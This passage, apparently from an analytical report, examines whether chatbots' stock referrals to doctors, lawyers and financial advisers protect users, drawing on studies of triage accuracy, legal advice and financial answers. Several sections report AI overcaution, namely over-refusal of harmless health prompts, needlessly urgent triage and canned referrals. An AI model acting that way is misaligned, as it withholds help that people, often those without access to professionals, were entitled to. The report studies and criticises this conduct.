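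*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher refusal rates. The researchers had a model rewrite harmful health prompts as harmless ones that still looked risky, then tested 30 models on the results. On the hardest 1,000 prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. But a prompt counted as hard only if at least ten of the 30 models had refused it, which partly explains the high rates. Some of the prompts may also not have been fully harmless, because the researchers kept any prompt that four of seven moderation models judged safe.

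The two sets of figures are compatible. A man with a headache will almost certainly get an answer, while a mother who asks how teenagers misuse cough medicine may not, because her question resembles one from someone planning to misuse it. Canned referrals also appear in exchanges that no benchmark would include. Tang and colleagues' interviewee got one after mentioning feeling tired after one drink.

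Medical disclaimers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of replies saying that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline continued among later models. Suggestions to consult a physician didn't count as disclaimers, so the study doesn't show that referrals have become rarer.

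The old disclaimers were poorly matched to the danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its mental health replies but in only 0.3% of its replies about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can hurt someone within hours. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the question, because users may mistake fluent text for a clinician's advice. The worry is reasonable, but they measured the wording of replies and didn't measure what readers did. Knowing that the chatbot isn't a doctor wouldn't help the man with the headache decide whether to go to hospital.

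### What the model knows and what the user does

An answer protects people only if it improves their decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots' answers do so, in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors and imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

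Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the action and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts suggest that information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Relevant conditions appeared in users' final answers only about half as often as in the conversations. The models made about two suggestions per conversation,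 of which only a third were correct, and users' final lists were barely more accurate.

The models were also sometimes inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

No group in the trial was told only to "see a doctor", so the trial can't show whether the chatbots' answers were better or worse than that advice alone. It does provide some evidence on one argument for refusing, that people won't seek care if they feel a chatbot has answered their question. Participants who used a chatbot didn't rate their scenarios as less urgent than the control group did, although both groups tended to underestimate the urgency. People with a real headache might behave differently, since fear and pain affect what they type and how carefully they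 read.

### Better diagnosis in simulated cases

The models in that trial date from 2024, and AI has since become much better at diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On a separate set of emergency department cases, it scored 80%, about 1.7 times the physicians' rate.

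The test was unusually hard for the physicians, because specialists or teams would normally handle the complex cases and the study included neither. Still, the result makes it hard to justify "see a doctor" by saying that AI lacks the medical knowledge. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best, so ordinary chatbots probably have some of the same ability.

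The simulation leaves out much of what went wrong in Bean and colleagues' trial. When MAI-DxO asks about a symptom or orders a test, it gets the information it needs. The man with the headache may not know that the speed of onset matters, and he can't order himself a brain scan at eleven at night. Published cases are also chosen because the patient had a notable illness. Most people who ask about a headache don't have one, and a chatbot has to recognise that too.

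Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models to test how well simulated patients stand in for real ones. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the humans did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios the humans found difficult. An AI that diagnoses better should help real users, especially if it asks good questions, but a simulation can't show by how much. Microsoft's study didn't establish patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

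### When a chatbot misjudges the urgency

Someone deciding whether to go to hospital needs to know the urgency more than the exact diagnosis. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, judges urgency. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 replies. The table covers the half for which doctors had agreed on a single correct level of care.

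| Correct level of care | Replies | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 replies. Across both tests, 33 of 192 emergency replies (17%) were not urgent enough. Neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose.

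In the asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but treated it as less serious because he could still speak in full sentences, and told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A referral with no deadline, such as "see a doctor", would have failed him in much the same way.

For people who could safely stay home, the usual mistake was too much caution. The overcautious replies mostly recommended an unnecessary appointment, and none sent these people to an emergency department. When the scenario gave only symptoms and history, which is all most people at home can provide, 95.3% of replies to this group were too urgent, compared with 34.4% when it included findings. For example, replies usually told a patient with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within two days unless he already had a negative strep test. Many doctors would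 find that forgivable, but unnecessary visits take time and often cost money. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious health replies can also be harmful in themselves, especially to people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

In borderline cases, the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, though nearly all stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. A man who adds that his wife thinks his headache is just stress may therefore get different advice.

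The test required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four levels. In an ordinary conversation, it might have told the asthma patient to book an appointment but go to hospital at once if his breathing got worse, which would have given him some protection. Newer models seem to do better, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%.

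Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis banner, which links to the 988 crisis line. It appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts. For one 27-year-old, it appeared in all 16 replies when the description gave only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal lab results, which don't show whether he was in danger. The replies without the banner still recommended professional care within two days, but they lacked its link to someone he could contact that night. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

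### Do people go?

Telephone triage offers the best evidence on whether people follow medical referrals. In England, people with an urgent but not life-threatening problem can call NHS 111, where staff tell them what kind of care to seek. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues linked London calls from 2013 to 2017 to records of urgent care and found that callers followed the advice 49% of the time (*To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, 2022). Tran, Gibson and colleagues did a similar study in Australia (*Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, 2017), and *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* gives median compliance rates from an earlier review.

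| Source | Told to see a doctor | Told to get emergency or urgent care | Told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakubulwa and colleagues | 35% | 43% | 81% |
| Tran and colleagues | 64.6% | 68.6% | 77.5% |
| *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* | 66% | 75% | 77% |

Advice to stay home has the highest rate in all three rows, presumably because following it takes no effort. The London figure for seeing a doctor is almost certainly too low, because the records included family doctors' out-of-hours services but not their daytime appointments. A caller who saw her own doctor the next morning would appear to have ignored the advice. About two thirds of the calls also had no record of what the advice was. People who call a triage line and are told to see a doctor therefore probably do so closer to two thirds of the time than one third.

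People may be less likely to follow medical advice they get online than advice they get by phone. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* found that 57% to 67.5% of users followed the advice they got. In one comparison, 67.5% of people who used NHS 111's website followed its advice, against 88% of those who phoned. The evidence is thin, and the 57% comes from only 35 people who answered a follow-up survey, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. Users told to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department often preferred to see a family doctor or manage at home, partly because they thought the tools were too cautious. If a chatbot sends people to a doctor too often, they may likewise ignore it when the danger is real.

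American chatbot users may be harder to persuade than any of these callers, because they often have to pay for care, which is mostly free on the NHS. A national poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 58% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. This doesn't show how many followed a chatbot's advice, because the poll didn't ask whether the AI had recommended a visit, and some would have gone anyway. Gallup found that 59% of recent users had turned to AI to do their own research before seeing a doctor.

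Others turn to AI because they have trouble seeing a doctor. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000, and 38% of users under 30 had trouble finding a provider or an appointment. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports similar results from a larger survey, in which 27% of recent users hadn't wanted to pay for a visit and 14% couldn't pay for one.

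These surveys show why people ask a chatbot. They don't measure how cost affects whether people follow its referral, but the effect is probably large. Among callers to the American suicide lifeline, those with insurance were much more likely to use a referral than those without. A chatbot shouldn't call an emergency less urgent because the patient is uninsured, and ChatGPT Health's recommendations didn't change significantly when the scenarios mentioned insurance, transport or work. But a chatbot could still fit the referral to the person's circumstances, for instance by naming a low-cost clinic or suggesting a pharmacist when that would be enough.

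### Where a bare referral works and where it fails

Telling someone only to see a doctor works best when they need a physical examination, can wait a few days for it and can get an appointment. For a new breast lump or a mole that has changed shape, the most useful answer is that a doctor needs to look at it, because no chatbot can rule out cancer from a typed description. Adding a reason and a time limit would probably still help, since callers to triage lines were more likely to follow advice when staff communicated well.

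Telling people to see a doctor protects them poorly when an answer would settle what to do today. A woman who wants to know whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood pressure tablets needs an answer before bedtime, from the chatbot or a pharmacist. In KFF's poll, 28% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Telling them to ask their doctor adds nothing, because they already plan to.

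About one in six American adults used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care. A chatbot that recommends a doctor to everyone can't help them decide, because it gives the same advice whether they are healthy or seriously ill.

"See a doctor" is most dangerous as advice when patients don't recognise that they have an emergency. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a headache, and 100 of them need an emergency department that night. If the chatbot only says "see a doctor" and half comply, about 5,000 people make appointments, including 50 of the 100, most of whom will be seen too late. If the chatbot instead asks how the headache began, it might recognise 80 of the 100 emergencies and tell those people to go to hospital. If 60% of them go, 48 arrive in time.

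The other 20 might get false reassurance. Even if all of them stayed home as a result, the careful reply would still do better unless 48 or more of the 100 would have gone to hospital after the bare referral. But if the chatbot recognised only 48 of the emergencies, about ChatGPT Health's rate for asthma and ketoacidosis, just 29 people would arrive in time, and the bare referral could more easily do better. A chatbot can reduce the risk of false reassurance by listing the signs that mean "go now" even when it assesses the headache as harmless, so that a patient it has misjudged still has a chance to notice them.

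## Does "consult a lawyer" protect people with legal problems?

Telling people to consult a lawyer protects those who can reach one before their deadline, but many people with little money can't. Most chatbots now give legal advice as well as a referral, but lawyers who reviewed some of that advice found serious faults in it.

### Who can get a lawyer

Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). These problems include disputes in which people can lose a home, a job or custody of a child. Of those who didn't seek help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Over half of low-income Americans doubted they could find an affordable lawyer.

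Free legal aid meets only part of the need. The *2017 Justice Gap Report* estimated that low-income people would bring 1.7 million problems that year to legal aid organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation, and that more than half of those problems would get limited help or none because the organisations lacked the resources. A tenant who follows a referral to legal aid may therefore still end up without a lawyer.

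Curran's *Bridging the justice gap* cites a 2024 survey in England and Wales in which 32% of people with legal needs had not had them met. That survey wasn't limited to people on low incomes and measured unmet need differently, so the gap between the two countries is probably smaller than 92% and 32% suggest. *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor*, in Legal Futures, describes a government survey of 10,324 people in England and Wales. Half had had a legal problem in the previous 18 months, but only 5% of those had gone to a solicitors' firm, so "consult a lawyer" points people to a kind of help that few of them use. People with legal problems were more than three times as likely to go to another adviser, such as the local council, a trade union or the charity Citizens Advice.

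People who look for legal help often get some. In the Australian state of Victoria, 15% of those who sought help got none and another 24% got less than they wanted, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Report of the Pilot Victorian Legal Understanding and Lawyer Use (V-LULU) Survey* (2025). But most of those who didn't know where to find good information or advice got less help than they sought. A chatbot could tell them where to look, but "consult a lawyer" doesn't.

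### Referral fatigue

The more times a person is referred on, the less likely they are to reach the next adviser. Legal-needs researchers call this referral fatigue. In *A Trouble Shared*, Moorhead et al. (2006) credit Pascoe Pleasence and colleagues with measuring it in 2004, and warn that people's problems then go unresolved or get worse. If, say, 70% of people follow the first referral, 55% of those follow a second and 40% of those follow a third, about 15% reach the third adviser.

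A chatbot's referral uses up one of these steps, so it matters whether it sends the person to the right place. When community legal services in Western Australia turned people away, the problem was outside the service's scope in 46.2% of cases, the service had no capacity in 34%, and the person wasn't eligible in 10.9% (Community Legal WA, 2026). The services referred most of these people elsewhere. A chatbot that knew what each service covers could prevent many of the scope and eligibility failures, but not those caused by a lack of capacity. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, similarly argues in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that pointing people to services isn't enough while those services lack the resources to take on more work.

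Human advisers often make poor referrals too. For *Anatomy of Access* (2003), Moorhead and Sherr sent researchers to 294 legal advice providers, posing as clients with problems outside each provider's speciality. About half of the directions they got to other services were of questionable quality. Moorhead and his colleagues later watched advisers at work and saw some finding services in the phone book.

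The same research suggests that explaining a problem and leaving people to deal with it can also fail. Several advisers told Moorhead et al. that they wanted to empower their clients. This sometimes worked, but the instructions often confused clients, who then left the problem to get worse. Many were also coping with illness, debt or years of hardship. A chatbot that gives such a person a correct, seven-step explanation of eviction procedure may not help much more than one that tells them to consult a lawyer.

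### Where information ends and advice begins

Every American state restricts who may practise law, though the rules differ. In general, anyone may give legal information by explaining what the law says, but only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice by applying the law to a particular person's situation. Giving legal advice without a licence is the unauthorised practice of law, and it can lead to fines, court orders or jail.

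Telling the tenant with fourteen days to leave that "landlords usually need a court order to remove someone" is giving information, while adding "you don't have to leave on the fourteenth day" is probably giving advice. A confident reader can infer the second statement from the first, but a frightened one may not.

Rules against unlicensed legal practice exist because bad advice can do permanent damage. Immigrants who relied on unlicensed advisers have missed deadlines for legal residency and been deported, as Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) recount in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. Clients can sue a lawyer for malpractice and complain to the bar, and the lawyer must keep what they say confidential. These protections don't normally apply with an unlicensed adviser. But the rules also shield lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues cite research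 showing that lawyers file more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year.

Courts haven't settled whether software can break the rules against practising law without a licence. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, had done so. The state legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. This uncertainty gives companies another legal reason to prefer referring users to a lawyer without offering further help.

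### How often chatbots give legal advice

Most chatbots no longer just tell people to consult a lawyer. Escher and colleagues built a test from 65 court cases about unlicensed legal advisers in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote each client's situation in the first person and added three requests, such as to say which documents to file, help write them, and say which legal authorities to cite. They gave the conversations to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and collected 26,910 replies.

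A language model classified 58.4% of the replies as containing legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Between the two releases, Anthropic had dropped an instruction to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, although the models also differ in other ways.

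Still, 81.0% of replies suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organisation, so at least 39% contained both advice and a referral. Newer models referred people less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The drop within conversations was clearer, with 22 of the 23 models making fewer referrals after the first reply, typically by about 13 percentage points. The later requests usually asked for help with documents, so users were less likely to be told to see a lawyer when they were preparing something to file.

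The 58.4% counts replies that gave advice, whether or not the advice was harmful. The researchers wrote the requests to draw out advice, and they counted a whole reply as advice if any part of it gave some. In one foreclosure case, offering a template or a single legal citation was enough. This standard would fail an accurate reply that told the tenant what to do next and pass a canned referral.

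### What lawyers found wrong with the advice

Four lawyers each read ten of these conversations and complained mainly that the chatbots didn't ask enough questions. In a car accident case, for example, the chatbots didn't ask about possible brain or nerve injuries, though one lawyer said clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. Lawyers in an earlier study (Cheong et al., 2024) were also frustrated that chatbots recommended next steps without the facts that could change that advice.

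Some chatbots also accepted the user's view of the problem too readily. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale of their house, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested ways to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer said the first step would be to understand the owners' finances and whether they had alternatives. Delaying the sale might help mainly by giving them time to sell the house themselves for more money.

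Other faults could leave users worse off than no answer would. In immigration cases, chatbots listed too few documents, which could lead the authorities to reject an application. One asked for a user's arrest and removal history, although lawyer-client confidentiality would not protect anything the user typed. Llama 4 Scout suggested threatening to report an insurer to the regulator, which a lawyer said might count as extortion.

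These reviews can find errors, but four lawyers can't show how common the errors are. The lawyers had also read the original court cases, in which someone without a licence had often done damage, and this may have made them stricter. They judged the replies against good legal practice, but many users' alternative is a referral they can't follow. A canned referral also asks no questions and explains no options. It does avoid the false certainty and risky documents, so the lawyers' case against chatbot advice is strongest where filing the wrong paper exposes someone to a new danger, such as deportation.

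The lawyers did like some things. They praised replies that encouraged people to seek help and listed places to find it.

### Deadlines, states and invented cases

A chatbot can cite a real rule and still give the wrong deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could say "yes" and accurately quote the ordinary 30-day limit, but that answer would be wrong because the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

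Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three kinds of answer to each of six legal questions. The first stated the usual rule, and the second refused or gave a general disclaimer. The third gave only what the law supported on the facts provided, stated the condition it depended on and asked for any missing facts. They conclude that broad refusal isn't a solution, because it withholds procedural information that the law clearly supports. Their exercise shows how to grade answers and doesn't test any chatbot, but the third kind of answer is a good example of a safe completion in law.

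The right answer often depends on the state, and users may not mention theirs. When Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, its answer began with the stated assumption that the user was in California, so a user in Ohio could at least correct it.

The best-known legal error chatbots make is inventing citations. Judges have penalised people without lawyers for citing cases that don't exist, and a public database listed 2,199 court cases involving AI fabrications by October 2026. Invented citations are a serious danger for someone writing a legal brief, but they matter less to a tenant who needs to know what the notice on her door means and whom to call.

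### What people do with the answers

Many people seem to act on a chatbot's legal advice without checking it. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for a legal problem. Only a minority described checking the advice, for instance by asking a second chatbot or other Reddit users, though some of the others may have checked without saying so. In the *Objection Overruled!* experiments, with 288 participants in total, those who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. Chatbots have to do more to avoid mistakes if users can't be relied on to catch them.

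Court records give a rough idea of how people fare when they use AI in lawsuits. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. The paper also checked complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, for signs of AI writing. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win.

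This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. Cohen-Sasson inferred AI use from the text, and people with weak claims that no lawyer would take may be especially likely to use a chatbot. Some might not have sued without one. The figures are also weak evidence about eviction, where the landlord usually sues the tenant. A person who decides not to bring a weak lawsuit may save time and money, but a tenant who doesn't respond to an eviction suit will usually lose automatically.

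Court records also offer some evidence on whether getting an answer from a chatbot stops people from seeing a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-representation in federal courts grew most in cases that require a lot of drafting, and grew little where lawyers are cheap or easy to find. In appeals over Social Security benefits, where representatives handle most claims and the law caps their fees, the share of plaintiffs without a representative fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. People may therefore be using AI mostly where they had no good way to get a lawyer, though the study can't rule out other causes.

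### An eviction notice, answered two ways

Suppose the tenant's state gives her fourteen days to pay the overdue rent or leave, and five days to respond if the landlord then takes her to court. She asks the chatbot on day ten of the fourteen. (These rules are invented, and real ones vary.)

She gets the canned advice to consult a qualified attorney. She calls two law firms, can't afford either, and learns about legal aid on day thirteen.

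In the fuller reply, the chatbot first asks which state she lives in and whether the paper names a court or has a case number. After she answers, it tells her that she has four days left to pay, that the landlord can't remove her without a court order, and that she must respond within five days if court papers arrive. It advises her to start by calling the local legal aid line for tenants that day and giving them the date on the notice. It also suggests asking about help with the rent, and tells her where the court posts its response form in case legal aid can't take her case.

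Either reply can fail if the facts are different from what she or the chatbot believes:

| What is actually true | Canned referral | Fuller reply |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is a court summons | Gives no hint that she has only five days to respond | Tells her she has more time than she does, if it didn't ask about the court or she misread the paper |
| She lives in a state with shorter deadlines | Gives no date, right or wrong | Gives a date that is too late, if it guessed the state |
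| She rents a room in the owner's home, and different rules apply | Leaves her to find this out from a lawyer | May promise her a court hearing that she won't get |

The canned referral contains nothing false, but it fails the tenant in all three situations unless she reaches a lawyer quickly. The fuller reply can mislead her, though mostly about facts she could check in a minute. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tenants who describe a "notice" actually have a summons. If the chatbot didn't ask which document they had, and all 50 missed their court deadline as a result, it would have to save at least 50 homes among the other 950 tenants to make up for the harm. If it asked and identified 45 of the 50, it would have to save only five.

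When the chatbot still can't tell which deadline applies, it should give the tenant the earlier one for calling legal aid or responding to the court, because acting early does little harm and she could lose the apartment if she acts too late. It shouldn't do the same for moving out, because a tenant who leaves early to be safe has already lost her home.

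## Does "speak to a financial adviser" protect people with money questions?

Telling people to speak to a financial adviser can protect those who have savings to invest and can pay for advice, but most people struggling with debt need a different kind of help. Chatbots seem to answer money questions themselves, but tests in 2025 and 2026 found many of the answers incomplete or wrong, and users may not notice.

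### Who can use a financial adviser

Few people in the UK take professional financial advice. *More people have bank accounts*, from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 8.6% of people in its 2024 survey had received advice on investments, pensions or retirement planning in the previous year. Wealthier people are much more likely to take it. Baxter's *More adults turning to IFAs with four million taking advice in 2022* reports a rate of 31% among adults with at least £100,000 to invest, compared with 8.3% of all adults.

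In 2024, 15.8 million adults, or 29%, may have needed financial advice and didn't get it, according to Financial Planning Today's *16m people may not be getting the financial advice they need* (2025). The FCA counts about 31,000 advisers. If all 15.8 million people followed a chatbot's referral, each adviser would gain about 500 clients on top of the roughly 150 they now advise in a year.

Even that estimate leaves out people with little money. The FCA counts someone as possibly needing advice only if they have at least £10,000 in investments, savings or a pension. A person with no savings who owes £4,000 on a credit card isn't part of this "advice gap", and a financial adviser would probably be the wrong person to call. The better referral is usually a free debt charity such as StepChange or National Debtline, which can go through the person's budget, identify the most urgent debts and explain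 the options for dealing with lenders. People who aren't in debt can get free help too. In the 2024 survey, 17% had used government-backed guidance such as MoneyHelper, about twice the share that had taken professional advice.

In the United States, "speak to a financial adviser" is an even vaguer referral. Someone looking for a financial planner may find an adviser with a continuing duty to act in the client's interest, or a person who earns commission by selling insurance. American pollsters often ask only whether people have an adviser, a looser test than the FCA's, so the two countries' figures are hard to compare. For Americans in debt, the closest equivalent to the British charities is a nonprofit credit counselling agency, though it may charge for some services.

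### Guidance, advice and targeted support

British rules separate guidance from regulated advice. Guidance explains the options, as in "taking money out of a pension can mean paying tax on it." Regulated advice recommends something to a particular person, as in "you should take £10,000 out of yours this year." A firm needs the FCA's permission to give regulated advice and must make sure it suits the client, who can complain to an ombudsman. The boundary resembles the one between legal information and legal advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an FCA-commissioned study of AI in consumer finance, notes that the same problem arises with debt, savings and mortgages.

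Since April 6, 2026, firms have had an option in between, called targeted support. A firm with the new permission can make suggestions designed for a group of customers who share characteristics. For example, a pension provider might tell customers who are withdrawing money quickly that people in their position risk running out, and suggest a lower rate. Lovegrove explains in *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22* that the firm still can't make a personal recommendation. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that the existing markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people.

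Firms may offer targeted support only if they have reasonable grounds to think it will leave the client better off than no support would, according to Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025). This test is easier to pass than the definition of protection used here, because it compares the support with no help instead of with the best available help. Targeted support also covers only pensions and investments, so it does not help with credit card debt.

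The UK regulates financial activities whoever carries them out, so a bank whose chatbot gave targeted support would presumably need the same permission as one that used human staff. But the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT to be outside its remit. Mills points out that targeted support is designed for groups, while a chatbot's answer may draw on what the user has told it. A chatbot with no permission can therefore give a more personal answer than a bank that has permission for targeted support. Fatchett disputes the FCA's view that people who use these chatbots aren't receiving regulated advice (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, 2026).

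Mills recommended in July that the FCA review the issue within three to six months. In October, an FCA official said the FCA wouldn't push for a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Instead, Jessica Rusu, who leads the FCA's work on data, asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports.

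Such disclaimers could correct a common misunderstanding. The FCA surveyed 5,026 consumers about a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool gives investment advice, and only 40% knew they would have no formal route to compensation. But a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help anyone work out which answers are wrong.

### How chatbots answer money questions

Chatbots will readily make a personal recommendation if told to act as advisers. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven current models short client profiles, such as a person with $37,000 in savings and investments who was willing to take average risks, and asked what percentage the client should hold in stocks. The models appear to have given a usable answer to all but four of 77,014 requests. But the researchers had told the models to act as advisers and asked for a number, so this isn't the refusal rate for an ordinary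 person asking about a pension.

A 2026 test by Which?, a British consumer organisation, came closer to ordinary use. Its researchers asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common questions about money and marked the answers. They didn't count refusals, but refusals can't have been the norm, because even the lowest-scoring tool got 56% for relevance and usefulness. They didn't count disclaimers either, though Google told Which? that its products remind people to consult a professional on financial matters.

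Accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The tools did best on simple questions, including one on how to pay off debt. Other answers contained mistakes that could cost people money. ChatGPT described a savings account that didn't exist, and two tools quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. The tools also tended to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK.

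Referrals can also be wrong. ChatGPT directed people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Trying to contact it wastes one of the few attempts a person may make before referral fatigue leads them to give up.

Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with search turned on gave different results. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports even lower accuracy in a larger test by Saturn, a company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. The 17 current models passed 43% of the time on average, with 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which involved several tax rules and exact figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so people who can't afford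 an adviser may also be getting the worst answers.

Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that people still need advisers, and its marking was strict. An answer failed if it lacked any required figure, rule, warning or deadline, so "speak to a financial adviser" would have failed every question. More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, while 6.1% involved invented rules, or only 3% or 4% of all answers. An incomplete answer can still do serious harm if it leaves out a tax deadline, but many of the failed answers probably contained something useful.

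A chatbot can also have its facts right and still give unsuitable advice. Suitability depends on how much risk a person is willing to take and how much money they can afford to lose. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models focused almost entirely on willingness and neglected age, income, the investment timeline and how soon the client might need the money. A 63-year-old who plans to retire in two years and describes herself as adventurous might therefore get advice that would suit a 30-year-old. The models gave their advice in a single reply, and the paper leaves open whether they would do better if they could ask the client questions.

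Sometimes the user's question contains a mistake. In a 2025 test, Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free account for savings or investments, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice the error. Answering the question as asked could lead someone to break the tax rules, but refusing would leave them believing the wrong limit.

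Adding a disclaimer doesn't fix any of these problems, though it can improve a chatbot's score. *WildSEEK* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots, marks a reply down for giving personal guidance on debt or gambling without a disclaimer or referral. This check is reasonable, but a reply with a wrong interest rate and a prominent disclaimer could pass it. WildSEEK has a separate criterion for content that encourages risky financial behaviour, which is closer to what could hurt the user.

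### Can people tell good advice from bad?

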